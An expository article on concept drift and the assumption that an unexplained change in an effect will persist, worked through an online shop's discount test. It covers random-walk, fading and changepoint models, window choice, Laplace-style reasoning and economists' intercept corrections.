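# The assumption that an unexplained change in an effect will last: adaptive learning when context is hidden

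## What is assumed when an unexplained change in an effect is carried forward?

Adaptive learning systems, which shops use to set prices and banks use to catch fraud, revise their estimates as new data arrive. They depend on an estimate of some effect, meaning how much an outcome changes when someone takes an action. (When the system only predicts and nobody acts, the relation between the inputs and the outcome takes the place of the effect.) Sometimes an effect changes and nothing in the system's records explains why. The system still has to estimate the effect for next week, and most systems use a value close to the latest estimate. This practice relies on the persistence assumption, the working assumption that an unexplained change in an effect will continue at its current size. Machine learning researchers study this problem as concept drift, and it arises under other names in causal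 inference, economic forecasting and control engineering.

An online shop, for example, has spent ten weeks testing a discount on a randomly chosen share of its visitors. The discount adds 4 sales per 100 visitors, but because it also goes to people who would have paid full price, it is profitable only if it adds more than 7. In week 11 the measured effect rises to 10, and the shop finds no reason for the jump in its records. The effect rose because a rival ran out of stock, which the shop does not track. The shop now has to decide whether to offer the discount to everyone in week 12.

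A stockout changes the options a shopper has. Fisher, Gallino and Li (2016) used this in *Competition-Based Dynamic Pricing in Online Retailing*, where they modelled how shoppers choose among substitutable products from several retailers and used stockouts at one retailer and its competitors to estimate shoppers' preferences.

### Effects, contexts and drift

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment on one unit as the difference between the response the unit would give under the treatment and the response it would give without it. Nobody can observe both responses on the same unit, so experiments compare averages across groups. The shop's 4 is a difference between two such averages, so it can stay the same when sales change. If payday brings in the same number of extra buyers with and without the discount, sales rise and the effect stays at 4.

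A context is any condition that alters the size or sign of an effect. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, write the general idea as θ = f(c), with the parameters of a model depending on the context c. For the present problem it helps to divide the context into what the learner records, x, and what it does not, u. The effect at time t is then

τ(x_t, u_t)

and u is the hidden context. It need not be a single thing. *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator in RCT-to-target-population generalization of treatment effects*, a 2016 paper on carrying trial results over to other populations, allows its hidden variable to be either one actual characteristic or a quantity that combines several. Note that τ itself has no time subscript. By convention, whatever makes the effect change has to sit in x or in u, so u collects everything relevant that the shop failed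 to write down.

Suppose the shop records which device its visitors use. The discount adds 5 sales per 100 visitors on desktop computers and 2 per 100 on phones, and two thirds of visitors are on desktops, which gives the average of 4. If two thirds are instead on phones, the average drops to 3, even though visitors on each device respond as before. This is covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the recorded inputs but not in the outcome given those inputs. Concept drift, as the term is used here, is a change in the outcome given the inputs.

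Terminology for drift varies. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. They distinguish "real" drift, where P(y|x) changes, from "virtual" drift, where only P(x) changes. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, also define drift by the joint distribution, but use "pure covariate drift" when P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not.

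A hidden variable ties the two kinds of change together. What the shop sees is an average over the hidden context:

P_t(y|x) = Σ_u P(y|x, u) · P_t(u|x)

If P_t(u|x) changes, P_t(y|x) changes too, even when P(y|x, u) stays the same. The shop did not record its rival's stock, so the change in week 11 is concept drift; if it had, the same change would have been a covariate shift. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) lists changes in hidden variables among the possible causes of drift, and Widmer and Kubat's phrase "hidden contexts", in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, reflects the same idea.

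So whether a change counts as drift depends partly on what the learner knows. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines drift as an unforeseeable change, so hot summers don't count. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, also excludes known seasonality, but counts it as drift when the timing is uncertain. For example, ice cream sales peak every summer, but the peak can start at a different time each year.

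### Splitting the shift

Suppose the rival was fully stocked throughout weeks 1 to 10, and call that hidden context u₀. A stretch of time during which the hidden context, and so the effect, stays the same is a regime. Ten weeks in one regime let the shop estimate the normal effect for any mix of visitors, g(x) = τ(x, u₀). The change between an earlier week s and a later week t then splits in two:

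τ(x_t, u_t) − τ(x_s, u₀) = [g(x_t) − g(x_s)] + [τ(x_t, u_t) − g(x_t)]

The first bracket is the explained part, the distance the effect would have moved if only the recorded variables had changed. The second bracket is the unexplained shift; write it r(t). In week 11 the mix of devices was the usual one, so the explained part is 0 and r(11) = 10 − 4 = 6. (Measured effects also contain chance error, which Žliobaitė rightly does not count as drift, since the source of the data has not changed. Assume that the shop's test is large enough for chance not to matter.)

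The persistence assumption is the statement that, for the horizon k in question,

r(t + k) = r(t)

and the forecast that follows from it is g(x_{t+k}) + r(t). What the shop carries forward is the 6, not the 10. If it knows that two thirds of week 14's visitors will be on phones, the normal effect for that week is 3 and the forecast is 9.

Treating the change as an amount to add is itself a choice. The shop could instead have described the effect in week 11 as two and a half times its normal size. The forecast for week 14 would then be 7.5, barely worth the discount. Week 11 gives no reason to prefer adding over multiplying, because both give 10. *TEA-Time* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026), which points out that a trial's result is local to the time of the trial, uses a multiplicative form.

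A constant hidden context guarantees a constant r only if the recorded variables also stay the same, or if the hidden context adds the same amount whatever their values. Suppose the shortage affects only desktop visitors, adding 9 sales per 100 among them and none among phone users. The average over the usual mix is still 6, so week 11 looks the same. In week 14, with two thirds of visitors on phones, the shortage adds only 3, the true effect is 6, and the discount loses money, even though the rival's shortage hasn't changed. A shop with enough data could avoid this problem by estimating a separate unexplained shift for each kind of visitor.

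The same interplay can make the split ambiguous. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) studies the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a standard way of dividing a gap between two groups into a part that recorded variables explain and a part they do not. The analyst has to pick one group's input–outcome relation as the reference. In one set of intensive-care patients, mortality was 0.035 higher among men than among women. With women as the reference, the explained part of the gap was 0.021 and the unexplained part was 0.014. With men as the reference, the explained part was −0.007 and the unexplained part was 0.042. Across 139 subsets of the data, switching the reference changed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets under linear regression and in 76 under TabPFN, a pretrained transformer. The reversal was statistically significant at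 the 5% level in only 19 of those 76.

These are gaps in outcomes between groups of people, but the same algebra applies to shifts in an effect between weeks. Two learners can get different amounts to carry forward if one uses the old regime as its reference and the other uses the new one. The shop avoids this problem in week 11 because its recorded variables did not change. For systems that only predict, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) similarly attributes a change in a model's loss to three sources: an increase in harder cases that were already frequent in training, a changed relation between features and outcomes, and cases that were rare or absent in training.

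### Three claims it is easily confused with

The persistence assumption is that an effect which has changed will be stable from now on. It differs from the assumption Holland calls temporal stability, under which a unit's response to a condition does not depend on when the condition is applied. Holland says that careful work can make temporal stability plausible but no test can settle it. If a light had been flicking on and off for no apparent reason, he remarks, he would doubt what he learned from the switch. A shop that assumed temporal stability across all eleven weeks would have to dismiss week 11 as a fluke, whereas under the persistence assumption it can treat the change as real.

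Stationarity does not imply persistence either. A process is stationary, in the statistician's sense, if the probabilities that govern it do not depend on the date. If the rival runs out of stock and restocks at random, each with a fixed weekly probability, the whole process can be stationary. The effect still keeps moving between 4 and 10, so a forecast that it will stay at 10 forever is wrong.

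It is also not the claim that hidden variables do not matter. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, give a formula that makes the difference plain. They ask how far a trial's result will miss in another population when a hidden variable alters the effect. Under a linear model, and after adjustment for the recorded variables, the error is a product:

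error = (change in the effect per unit of u) × (difference in average u between the two populations)

The same comparison can be made between two weeks instead of two populations. Suppose u is the percentage of the rival's range that is out of stock, and each percentage point adds 0.1 to the discount's effect. If 60% of the range sells out, the product is 0.1 × 60 = 6. Claiming that hidden variables do not matter amounts to setting the 0.1 to zero, while claiming that the hidden variable has not moved amounts to setting the 60 to zero. The shop could not have told these claims apart in weeks 1 to 10, because either one makes the product zero. Week 11 rules out both. Persistence is the further assumption that the product will be the same at t + k as it is today, which could hold even if u changed, for example if one rival restocked just as another sold out.

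Persistence can also be confused with invariance. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) states the usual version of invariance, the covariate shift assumption, as follows: the distribution of unobserved variables given the observed ones is the same in every population. If this held across weeks, r(t) would always be zero, which week 11 contradicts. Part of the relation, the invariant component, may still hold in every regime considered even though the rest does not. For example, phone users may respond less than desktop users whatever the rival does. But an invariance claim covers all the regimes, past and future, while a persistence claim compares the unexplained shift at two dates, so the shop can believe either without the other.

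### How the assumption gets into a learning system

Anyone who designs a learner for changing data must assume something about the source of the next case. Žliobaitė calls this the future assumption and finds three options in the literature. The designer can assume that the next case comes from the same source as the current one, S_{t+1} = S_t. The designer can also estimate the source from the new input before its outcome arrives, usually by measuring how close the input is to past cases. Or the designer can train a rule to predict the change. Žliobaitė writes that the first option is the most common, "although rarely explicitly stated".

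If the shop assumes the source is unchanged, it expects an effect of 10 in week 12. To estimate the source from the new input, it would have to look at week 12's visitors as they arrive. That helps only if the shortage shows up in something the shop records, such as a surge of searches for the rival's best-selling products, and in the example it does not. To predict the change, the shop would need something like a hazard rate, the probability that the current regime ends in the next period given that it has lasted until now. The shop has little basis for estimating that rate, because it has seen only one shortage, which has not ended.

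Žliobaitė's same-source option concerns the whole distribution of the data one step ahead. The persistence assumption is similar, but it concerns only the unexplained part of an effect and may have to hold for many steps.

Designers seldom state this assumption, understandably, because no step in the usual procedure explicitly concerns the future. Khan and Sadaoui survey fifteen methods that detect drift by monitoring a model's performance. In the common procedure they describe, the model predicts each new case, the detector compares a measure of error with a threshold, and the model is retrained on a window of recent data once the measure crosses that threshold. They add that the new concept must "remain stable for some time" if the detector is to distinguish drift from noise. But retraining on recent data makes sense only if future data will resemble them.

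Learners that never test for drift and simply discount old data do the same thing more smoothly. Suppose that each week the shop's estimate keeps a share α of its old value and gives the rest of the weight to the new measurement. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the expected path after an abrupt change from A to B, for an estimate that had settled at A. After n periods under the new regime it is

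αⁿ · A + (1 − αⁿ) · B

With α = 0.5, A = 4 and B = 10, the shop's estimate is 7 after week 11, 8.5 after week 12 and 9.25 after week 13. For a week or two, this gradual adjustment is cautious about whether the change is real. But the estimate keeps approaching 10, and only new measurements can bring it back towards 4. A sliding window of W periods also reaches 10, because it drops the last measurement from the old regime after exactly W steps.

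The assumption must hold for longer when outcomes arrive late. *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2024) deals with forecasts made H steps ahead, whose outcomes become available for training only H steps later. The latest complete example therefore reflects conditions at least H steps old, and drift can occur between then and now. If the shop had to wait three weeks for returned goods before it could count its sales, a forecast that assumed current conditions would last would in practice rely on conditions from three weeks ago.

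### What could happen after week 11

The table shows five possible futures. In each, the mix of visitors is the usual one, so the normal effect stays at 4. The discount pays for itself in any week when its effect is above 7.

| The unexplained shift | What the rival does | Effect in weeks 12, 13, 14, 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts | Stays out of stock | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Fades | Refills its shelves bit by bit | 8.5, 7, 5.5, 4 |
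| Ends abruptly | Restocks fully after week 12 | 10, 4, 4, 4 |
| Changes size | Stays out of stock, and a second rival sells out in week 13 | 10, 13, 13, 13 |
| Recurs | Restocks after week 12, sells out again in week 15 | 10, 4, 4, 10 |

A forecast of 10 is right for week 12 in four of the five rows, but for week 13 in only one. These counts depend on the dates chosen, but they show why the assumption means little unless we specify the horizon k.

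An effect can fade in two ways that look alike in weekly averages. Žliobaitė calls a change gradual when the old and new sources are both active and the new one becomes increasingly likely, and incremental when the change passes through many slightly different sources. The rival might be fully stocked on some days and empty on others, with stocked days becoming more common, which would be a gradual change. Or it might restock one product line at a time, which would be incremental.

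A change that ends abruptly after a short time is called blip drift. Webb and colleagues give the example of Cyber Monday, the day of online sales after US Thanksgiving, when a shop's figures look unlike those of nearly any other day. They warn that a learner that adjusts to a blip may lose accuracy afterwards if it cannot recognise the blip and restore its old model. By their definitions, a concept must hold for some minimum time to count as stable, and a blip must end within some maximum time. Both limits depend on the field of application. So whether week 11 began a new regime or a blip depends on how long the shortage lasts, which the shop does not yet know.

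In the last row of the table, the normal regime returns in week 13 and the shortage returns in week 15. The return of an earlier regime after an absence is called recurrence. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* notes that an estimate weighted by recency treats a returning concept like a new one. With such an estimate, the shop would have to learn the effect of the second shortage from scratch.

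## When is carrying the change forward the best available forecast?

In week 11 the shop cannot know which of these futures it faces, so its forecast has to allow for all of them. If it wants the smallest squared error on average, the best forecast of the shift k weeks ahead is the mean over everything that could happen, given the shop's records. Carrying today's shift forward is therefore best when

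E[r(t + k) − r(t) | records] = 0

This condition is weaker than the persistence assumption. The shift can change every week, as long as the shop has no reason to expect it to move one way more than the other. (The normal effect stays at 4 from here on.)

### Shifts that wander

The simplest process that meets the condition is a random walk, in which next week's shift equals this week's plus a random step that averages zero. The shop sees only a measurement of the shift, y, which includes chance error:

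r(t + 1) = r(t) + step
y(t) = r(t) + noise

Statisticians call this the local-level model. Suppose the shop expected a shift of m this week and then measured y. Its best revised estimate lies part of the way from one to the other:

new estimate = m + K(y − m)

This is the smoothing rule from before, with the gain K equal to 1 − α, but the model now tells us what K should be. Express every variance as a multiple of the noise variance, and let q be the variance of the weekly steps in those units. If the error in m has variance p, the error in y has variance 1. The combination with the least error gives the measurement a weight of K = p/(p + 1), and the variance that remains is also p/(p + 1). Before the next measurement the shift takes another step, which adds q. After enough weeks the uncertainty settles down, so that p = K + q. Putting this into K = p/(p + 1) gives K² + qK − q = 0, and the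 positive solution is

K = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

*Martingale unobserved component models* (Shephard, 2013) gives the same steady gain, K, in a slightly different form. K is about 0.27 when q = 0.1 and about 0.62 when q = 1. If the shop's estimate of the shift was 0 and it then measures 6, its new estimate of the discount's effect is 5.6 with the smaller q and 7.7 with the larger. A single surprising week justifies the discount only if K is above one half, which requires q to be above 0.5. When chance error is negligible, as it was in week 11, q is very large, K is close to 1 and the shop carries forward nearly all of the 6.

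The gain, K, also determines how quickly old data stop mattering. Shephard gives a measurement from j weeks ago a relative weight of (1 − K)^j, which drops to about a tenth after about seven weeks with a gain of 0.27 and after between two and three weeks with 0.62. Nau, in *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, describes the extremes of forecasting with the average of all values so far and forecasting with the latest value alone.

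In 1956 Milton Friedman proposed that consumers forecast their income with an exponentially weighted average of past income, but he defended the rule only informally. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* recounts how John Muth arrived at the model by working backwards from Friedman's rule to a process for which it would be optimal. Muth's *Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighted Forecasts* (1960) showed that the rule is optimal for a series with two kinds of random shock, one that lasts a single period and one that lasts through all later periods. In such a series, the best forecast for the next period is also the best forecast for any later period, because both are estimates of the lasting part. In an example from QuantEcon, the one-period shocks have five times the standard deviation of the lasting ones. Then q is 0.04 and the gain is 0.181, so the forecaster treats less than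 a fifth of each surprise as lasting.

The forecast is the same for every future week, but it becomes less accurate further ahead. The expected squared error for the true shift k weeks ahead is K + kq, in units of the noise variance. With q = 0.1, it grows from 0.37 one week ahead to 1.27 ten weeks ahead, although no other forecast from the same records would do better.

The steps don't have to be the same size every week. Shephard allows for this by replacing the random walk with a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its current value. Carrying the estimate forward is still best, but the gain now changes from week to week because q differs between calm and turbulent periods. The argument does require the expected change to be zero, and the shop has some reason to doubt that. Its effect stayed at 4 for ten weeks and then jumped, which looks much more like a departure from normal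 than a random walk.

### Shifts that fade

Suppose the rival refills its shelves bit by bit, so that on average a fraction ρ of each week's shift is left the week after:

r(t + 1) = ρ · r(t) + step, with ρ between 0 and 1

The expected shift is multiplied by ρ each week, so k weeks ahead it is ρ^k · r(t). With ρ = 0.8, the shop should forecast an effect of 8.8 for week 12, 7.84 for week 13, 7.07 for week 14 and 6.46 for week 15. A discount that is clearly profitable today would lose money in four weeks, even if nothing else unexpected happens.

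A small departure from ρ = 1 changes the forecast little at first but a great deal over time. With ρ = 0.95, the expected shift next week is 5.7 instead of 6, a difference that a noisy weekly test could easily miss. Twenty weeks ahead, the expected shift is about 2.1 instead of 6.

A shift can also have a lasting part and a fading part. Shephard includes a model of this, a random walk plus a component that decays at rate ρ. If 2 of the shop's 6 extra sales last and the other 4 fade with ρ = 0.8, the forecast is 6 + 4(0.8)^k, which stays above 7 for six weeks instead of three. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) instead combines slow drift with abrupt change. It represents drift by an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the continuous-time counterpart of a fading shift, and abrupt change by the time since the model's parameters last reset.

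### Shifts that end all at once

Now let the shift stay at exactly 6 until the rival restocks, and then drop to 0 for good. If the hazard rate is h every week, the shift survives k more weeks with probability S = (1 − h)^k, and the mean forecast of the effect is

4 + 6(1 − h)^k

In the table, h = 0.1. The last three columns give the expected squared error of three forecasts: carrying the 10 forward, reverting to 4, and using the mean in the third column.

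| Weeks ahead | Chance the shift survives | Mean forecast | Error if carried forward | Error if reverted | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 9.40 | 3.6 | 32.4 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 8.37 | 9.8 | 26.2 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 7.19 | 16.9 | 19.1 | 9.0 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 6.87 | 18.8 | 17.2 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 5.69 | 25.8 | 10.2 | 7.3 |

If the shop had to fix its plans in week 11, it should schedule the discount for week 17 but not for week 18.

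The error columns follow from one formula. Suppose the shop carries forward a share v of the shift, whose size is d. With probability S it misses by (1 − v)d, and otherwise it misses by vd. The expected squared error is

S(1 − v)²d² + (1 − S)v²d² = d²[(v − S)² + S(1 − S)]

Carrying the whole shift forward (v = 1) has a smaller error than reverting (v = 0) only while S is above 0.5, meaning the shift is more likely than not to still be there. With a weekly hazard of 0.2, this is true for only three weeks, compared with thirteen weeks for a hazard of 0.05. The best choice is v = S, which has a smaller error than either option whenever S is strictly between 0 and 1.

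The true effect will be either 10 or 4, never 7.19, but the mean is still the right forecast for the shop because its profit rises in proportion to the effect. For someone who wants the smallest absolute error, the median is the better forecast. It is 10 while S is above one half and 4 afterwards, so by that measure carrying the whole shift forward is exactly right up to week 17. The shop's decision also depends on its break-even point, which happens to lie midway between 4 and 10, so the decision flips just as S passes one half. If only an effect above 9 were profitable, the discount would be worth planning just one week ahead.

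*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) turns this kind of reasoning into a learning method. Its algorithm keeps a probability for every possible age of the current regime. With each new measurement, it weights each age by how well that age predicted the measurement. It then divides each age's probability in two, giving a share equal to the hazard to the possibility that the regime ended and the rest to the possibility that it continued. The forecast is a weighted average of the predictions for each possible age, each using only the data since the regime would have begun.

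In their model, though, a new regime's parameters are drawn independently of what came before, so a new regime does not restore an old one. If the effect will average m after the shift ends, the forecast becomes 10S + m(1 − S). With m = 4 this gives the figures in the table, but with m = 10 it gives 10 at every horizon, however high the hazard. So a high hazard counts against carrying the shift forward only if the shop also has some idea where the effect will go next. Here it does, because the effect spent ten weeks at 4.

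### How far back to look when the effect drifts

All of this takes the current effect as known or already estimated. A shop that estimates it by averaging recent weeks must also decide how many weeks to use. Suppose the effect drifts by Δ per week in one direction and each weekly measurement has noise with standard deviation σ. An average of w weeks has noise of σ/√w. It also lags behind, because its data are about w/2 weeks old on average, which adds a bias of about Δw/2. The total is

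σ/√w + Δw/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives w^(3/2) = σ/Δ, so the best window is

w = (σ/Δ)^(2/3)

If the noise is 0.8 and the drift is 0.1 a week, the best window is four weeks, with a total error of 0.6. A one-week window gives 0.85 and a sixteen-week window gives 1.0. Minimising squared error instead makes the best window about 26% longer but leaves the two-thirds power unchanged. If the shop repeats the average as its forecast for k weeks ahead, the drift adds another kΔ to the error. That term does not depend on w, so the best window is still four weeks, but the error at ten weeks is 1.6. Carrying the average forward makes sense only if the shop does not know the direction of the drift, because otherwise it should extrapolate.

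The same power appears in much more general learning problems. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes earlier results in which the statistical error falls as √(ν/r) and the drift error grows as rΔ, where r is the number of recent examples and ν measures how flexible the model is. The best r is then proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3). These results require a known upper limit on the drift, a requirement Mazzetto and Upfal call unrealistic. Their algorithm starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window until the data from the longer and shorter windows differ by more than noise would explain. They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best bound available to someone who knew the drift in advance.

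Financial forecasters choose how much past data to use in similar ways. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) compares forecasting models over the look-back window that minimises the sum of the estimated errors from stale data and from noise. In *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, Li, Lyu and Wang (2026) check whether each window's estimate fits any shorter, more recent window significantly worse than that shorter window's own estimate does. They pick the longest window for which this never happens. In their simulations of sudden breaks, smooth changes and shifting volatility, this method generally did better than a fixed window, though not in every scenario.

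Faster drift usually calls for shorter memory. In *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*, Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018) generated streams of 5,000 examples with controlled rates of drift and tried windows of 20, 50 and 500 examples. Under fast drift, naive Bayes, a very simple classifier, did best with the window of 20. Unexpectedly, two classifiers that were more flexible did better with longer windows. The researchers think these classifiers could not track the drifting relations, so longer windows helped only by making estimates of the few fixed relations more precise.

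The two-thirds rule does not apply after a single jump. The best window then starts at the jump, so it should grow by a week every week. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compared fixed training windows of 100 to 2,000 observations on data with one drift. The largest window adapted more slowly than the smallest but ended with better performance. In week 12, the shop's best window would be two weeks long, but the shop can use it only after noticing the jump, which takes time.

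### Simplicity and frequent updates

People who carry a shift forward seldom calculate any of this. Some informally defend the choice as the simplest hypothesis, but simplicity gives little reason to prefer a constant effect, because "week 11 was an exception" is also simple and involves only values the shop has already seen. A long spell without change is also a strong assumption. To last twelve weeks, the shift must survive twelve separate chances to end, and even at a weekly hazard of 0.1 it probably will not.

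Simplicity is more useful for choosing the shape of the hazard than its level. *BLAST* (2025), which detects changes in streams of images, recommends using any knowledge of how changes arise and otherwise suggests a constant hazard of 1/λ as a natural choice. The value of λ must still be chosen. Adams and MacKay set it to 250 trading days for the Dow Jones index and to 1,000 weeks for coal-mining disasters. *Bayesian Autoregressive Online Change-Point Detection with Time-Varying Parameters* (2024) tunes the hazard on a small sample of the series. The shop has hardly any data to tune on because it has only a single unfinished shift.

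Effects close together in time tend to be alike, which may be another reason to expect a change to last. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (Read, 2018) argues that concept drift always implies some dependence over time, which supports learning from recent data. But the proof considers a single switch after which the old concept never comes back, so it assumes that the change is permanent and cannot be used to show that it is.

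A better defence is that the shop will update next week anyway, so the assumption only has to hold until then. Over one week that is nearly right, since at a hazard of 0.1, carrying the 10 forward has an expected squared error of 3.6, against 3.24 for the best forecast. Many learning methods are built for such one-step-ahead forecasts. *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) brings together methods that assume gradual drift, abrupt resets or switching between states. In this framework, the forecast for the next case uses the current parameters, averaged over the learner's uncertainty about them.

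However, the assumption has to hold until the decision ends, not just until the next update. If each promotion runs for four weeks and sales figures again arrive three weeks late, the last week of a promotion is seven weeks after the latest week the shop has figures for. At a hazard of 0.1, the expected effect has fallen to 6.87 by then. The promotion as a whole is still profitable on average, but its final week is not. Measuring daily would not help, because the chance that the shift lasts seven weeks does not depend on how often the shop measures.

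### Ignorance of the cause, and the age of a shift

If the shop doesn't know why the effect rose, it has no reason to expect the effect either to fall or to stay up, so not knowing the cause doesn't justify carrying the change forward. The hazard could be 0.01 or 0.5, and the two values lead to very different forecasts. To make a forecast without knowing the cause, the shop has to say how plausible each hazard is.

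*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes Laplace's treatment of the problem, which assumes that every constant hazard between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. If a run has then survived n opportunities to end, the probability that it ends at the next one is 1/(n + 2). In week 11 the shop's shift has just appeared, so n = 0 and the probability is one half. Someone who starts with Laplace's assumption would therefore carry forward only part of the shift, forecasting 4 + 6 × ½ = 7 for week 12, which is exactly the break-even point, and 6 for week 13.

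The longer the shift has lasted, the further ahead the shop can carry it. By the same calculation, a shift that has survived n weekly opportunities to end has a (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) chance of surviving k more weeks, which is above one half for any k up to n. A shift that has survived nine such opportunities is therefore worth carrying nine weeks ahead. Ord's paper is about this pattern, called the Lindy effect, in which things that have lasted longer can be expected to last longer still. The pattern can occur even if the shift does not become more robust with age. If the shop knew the hazard and it was constant, the shift's age would not affect the forecast. When the hazard is unknown, each week of survival is evidence against high values, so the shop's estimate of the hazard falls even though the rival's chance of restocking has not changed.

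Ord also discusses a related argument by the astrophysicist Richard Gott that something we come upon at a random moment in its life has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. Gott applied the idea to the 44 Broadway plays running when his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within his 95% ranges. But those ranges were very wide, with an upper end 39 times the play's age at the time. Ord points out that an estimate that is too high as often as it is too low can still be far off. For example, someone who used the rule instead of life tables would guess that a person of 80 had another 80 years to live. Even rough knowledge of how long similar effects last should replace the rule.

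A shift can also become more likely to end as it ages. Lifetimes are often described with the Weibull distribution. Ord explains elsewhere that its shape parameter is below 1 if the hazard falls with age and above 1 if it rises. Ord also shows that uncertainty about the scale of a rising hazard can outweigh the rise if the hazard grows as a power of time, but not if it grows exponentially.

Suppose two shops have the same sales records, which show the effect at 10 for five weeks, from week 11 to week 15, and neither has identified the cause. The first shop thinks the cause was equally likely to be brief, with a hazard of 0.5, or long-lasting, with a hazard of 0.02, so its overall hazard was 0.26 at the start. Now that the change has lasted four more weeks, a brief cause is improbable, the hazard is down to about 0.05, and the forecast for week 16 is 9.7. The second shop suspects a supply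 problem that lasts from one to six weeks, with each length equally likely. Its hazard was one in six after the first week, but after five weeks only two possible lengths remain, so the hazard is one half and the forecast is 7.

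## What do economic forecasters and control engineers do with a change they cannot explain?

Economic forecasters and control engineers often have to act before they know why a prediction failed. They usually start by taking the gap between the latest outcome and the model's prediction and adding it to later predictions, which doesn't require guessing the cause.

### Adding the last error to the next forecast

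Economists call this intercept correction, because adding a fixed amount to every forecast has the same effect as changing the model's intercept. For the shop, the forecaster adds week 11's unexplained shift of 6 to every later forecast of 4.

*A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026) recounts the history of "add factors", the corrections that economists make to a model's forecasts. Klein, who described them in 1971, based them on recent forecast errors but does not seem to have investigated why they helped. In 1979 Young explained that add factors project past errors into the future when the errors come from unknown sources that the forecaster expects to persist. He was openly stating the persistence assumption, which usually goes unstated. The practice had a bad reputation, and some economists called the corrections "con adjustments".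 Hendry once asked at a US Federal Reserve meeting why anyone would adjust the forecasts of a good model, but he changed his mind while advising a UK parliamentary committee in 1991. Add factors are still in use. *Using Add Factors*, from the manual of the econometrics program EViews, recommends them when a model has fit recent data poorly and "we suspect this will persist into the forecast period".

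Suppose the shop plans weeks 12 to 14 at the end of week 11. If the rival stays out of stock, the effect is 10 in all three weeks, so the corrected forecast is right and the uncorrected forecast of 4 is 6 too low each week. But if a software fault counted some orders twice in week 11 and the true effect stayed at 4, the uncorrected forecast is right and the corrected one is 6 too high each week. The shop's records for week 11 are the same in both cases. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) point out in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that forecasters cannot tell a break from a measurement error using a single data point, and that the two call for opposite corrections.

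Even when the shift is real and lasting, the latest error is a noisy measure of it. If the shift is d and each measurement has noise with variance σ², the expected squared errors in predicting the next measurement are

without correction: d² + σ²
with correction: 2σ²

The corrected forecast contains noise twice, once from the week it predicts and once from the week that supplied the correction. It is therefore better only if the shift is larger than the standard deviation of the noise. With a standard deviation of 2 and a shift of 6, the correction cuts the expected squared error from 40 to 8. With no shift, it raises the error from 4 to 8. Averaging the last m errors brings the corrected figure down to (1 + 1/m)σ², provided the shift came before all of them. (Using the whole of the latest error is the same as a gain of 1, which the random-walk model supports only when chance error is negligible.)

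Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, proved that a constant correction gives unbiased forecasts if the model's intercept has changed once, before the forecast, and nothing else changes. They then tried corrections on a model of UK wages, prices and unemployment estimated on data up to the end of 1979. The economy changed soon afterwards, and the model's forecasts of earnings for the 1980s and early 1990s were too high.

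Four quarters ahead, the typical (root mean square) error in earnings was 5.2% without a correction, 4.5% with the latest error added and 3.2% with the average of the last four errors added. Twelve quarters ahead, the figures were 9.6%, 12.6% and 9.0%. At twelve quarters, adding the latest error cut the average error by almost two thirds but more than tripled the spread around it, so the forecasts were worse overall.

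The unemployment equation predicted changes in unemployment, so a constant correction added the same amount again every quarter and the errors grew rapidly. Clements and Hendry instead halved the correction each quarter, much as the shop would if it expected its shift to fade.

Economists especially need such corrections because many of their models include a pull back towards a long-run relation. Suppose the shop's model predicted that each week's effect would be halfway between the previous week's effect and 4. As long as the effect stayed at 10, the model would forecast 7 and miss by 3 every week. Adding last week's miss of 3 repairs the forecast. When the rival restocks, though, the correction makes the forecasts worse for two weeks. In the first week, the corrected forecast is 10 instead of 7, when the true effect is 4. The uncorrected model's error that week is −3, so the next corrected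 forecast is 1 instead of 4.

Castle, Clements and Hendry describe corrections as insurance, with larger random errors as the premium. From 2008 to mid-2011, during and after the financial crisis, adding the last error to a simple model of annual UK growth cut its typical one-quarter-ahead error from 1.65 to 0.98 percentage points. Unemployment rose surprisingly little over roughly the same period, and the same kind of correction raised one unemployment model's typical error from 0.90 to 1.10 points. The unemployment comparison has only six annual forecasts, but both results are what we would expect from the formula for squared errors. Robust methods beat the standard models of unemployment in 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment itself shifted.

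### What a single large error can mean

Besides a lasting step or a one-off error, an unexplained change could be the start of a climb. Castle, Doornik and Hendry compare three readings of a large forecast error: an impulse, which affects one period only; a step to a new level; and a change of trend. They allow the new trend to be either linear or logarithmic, where a logarithmic trend rises quickly at first and then more slowly. In the shop example, all three readings give the same value for week 11 but different values for every later week.

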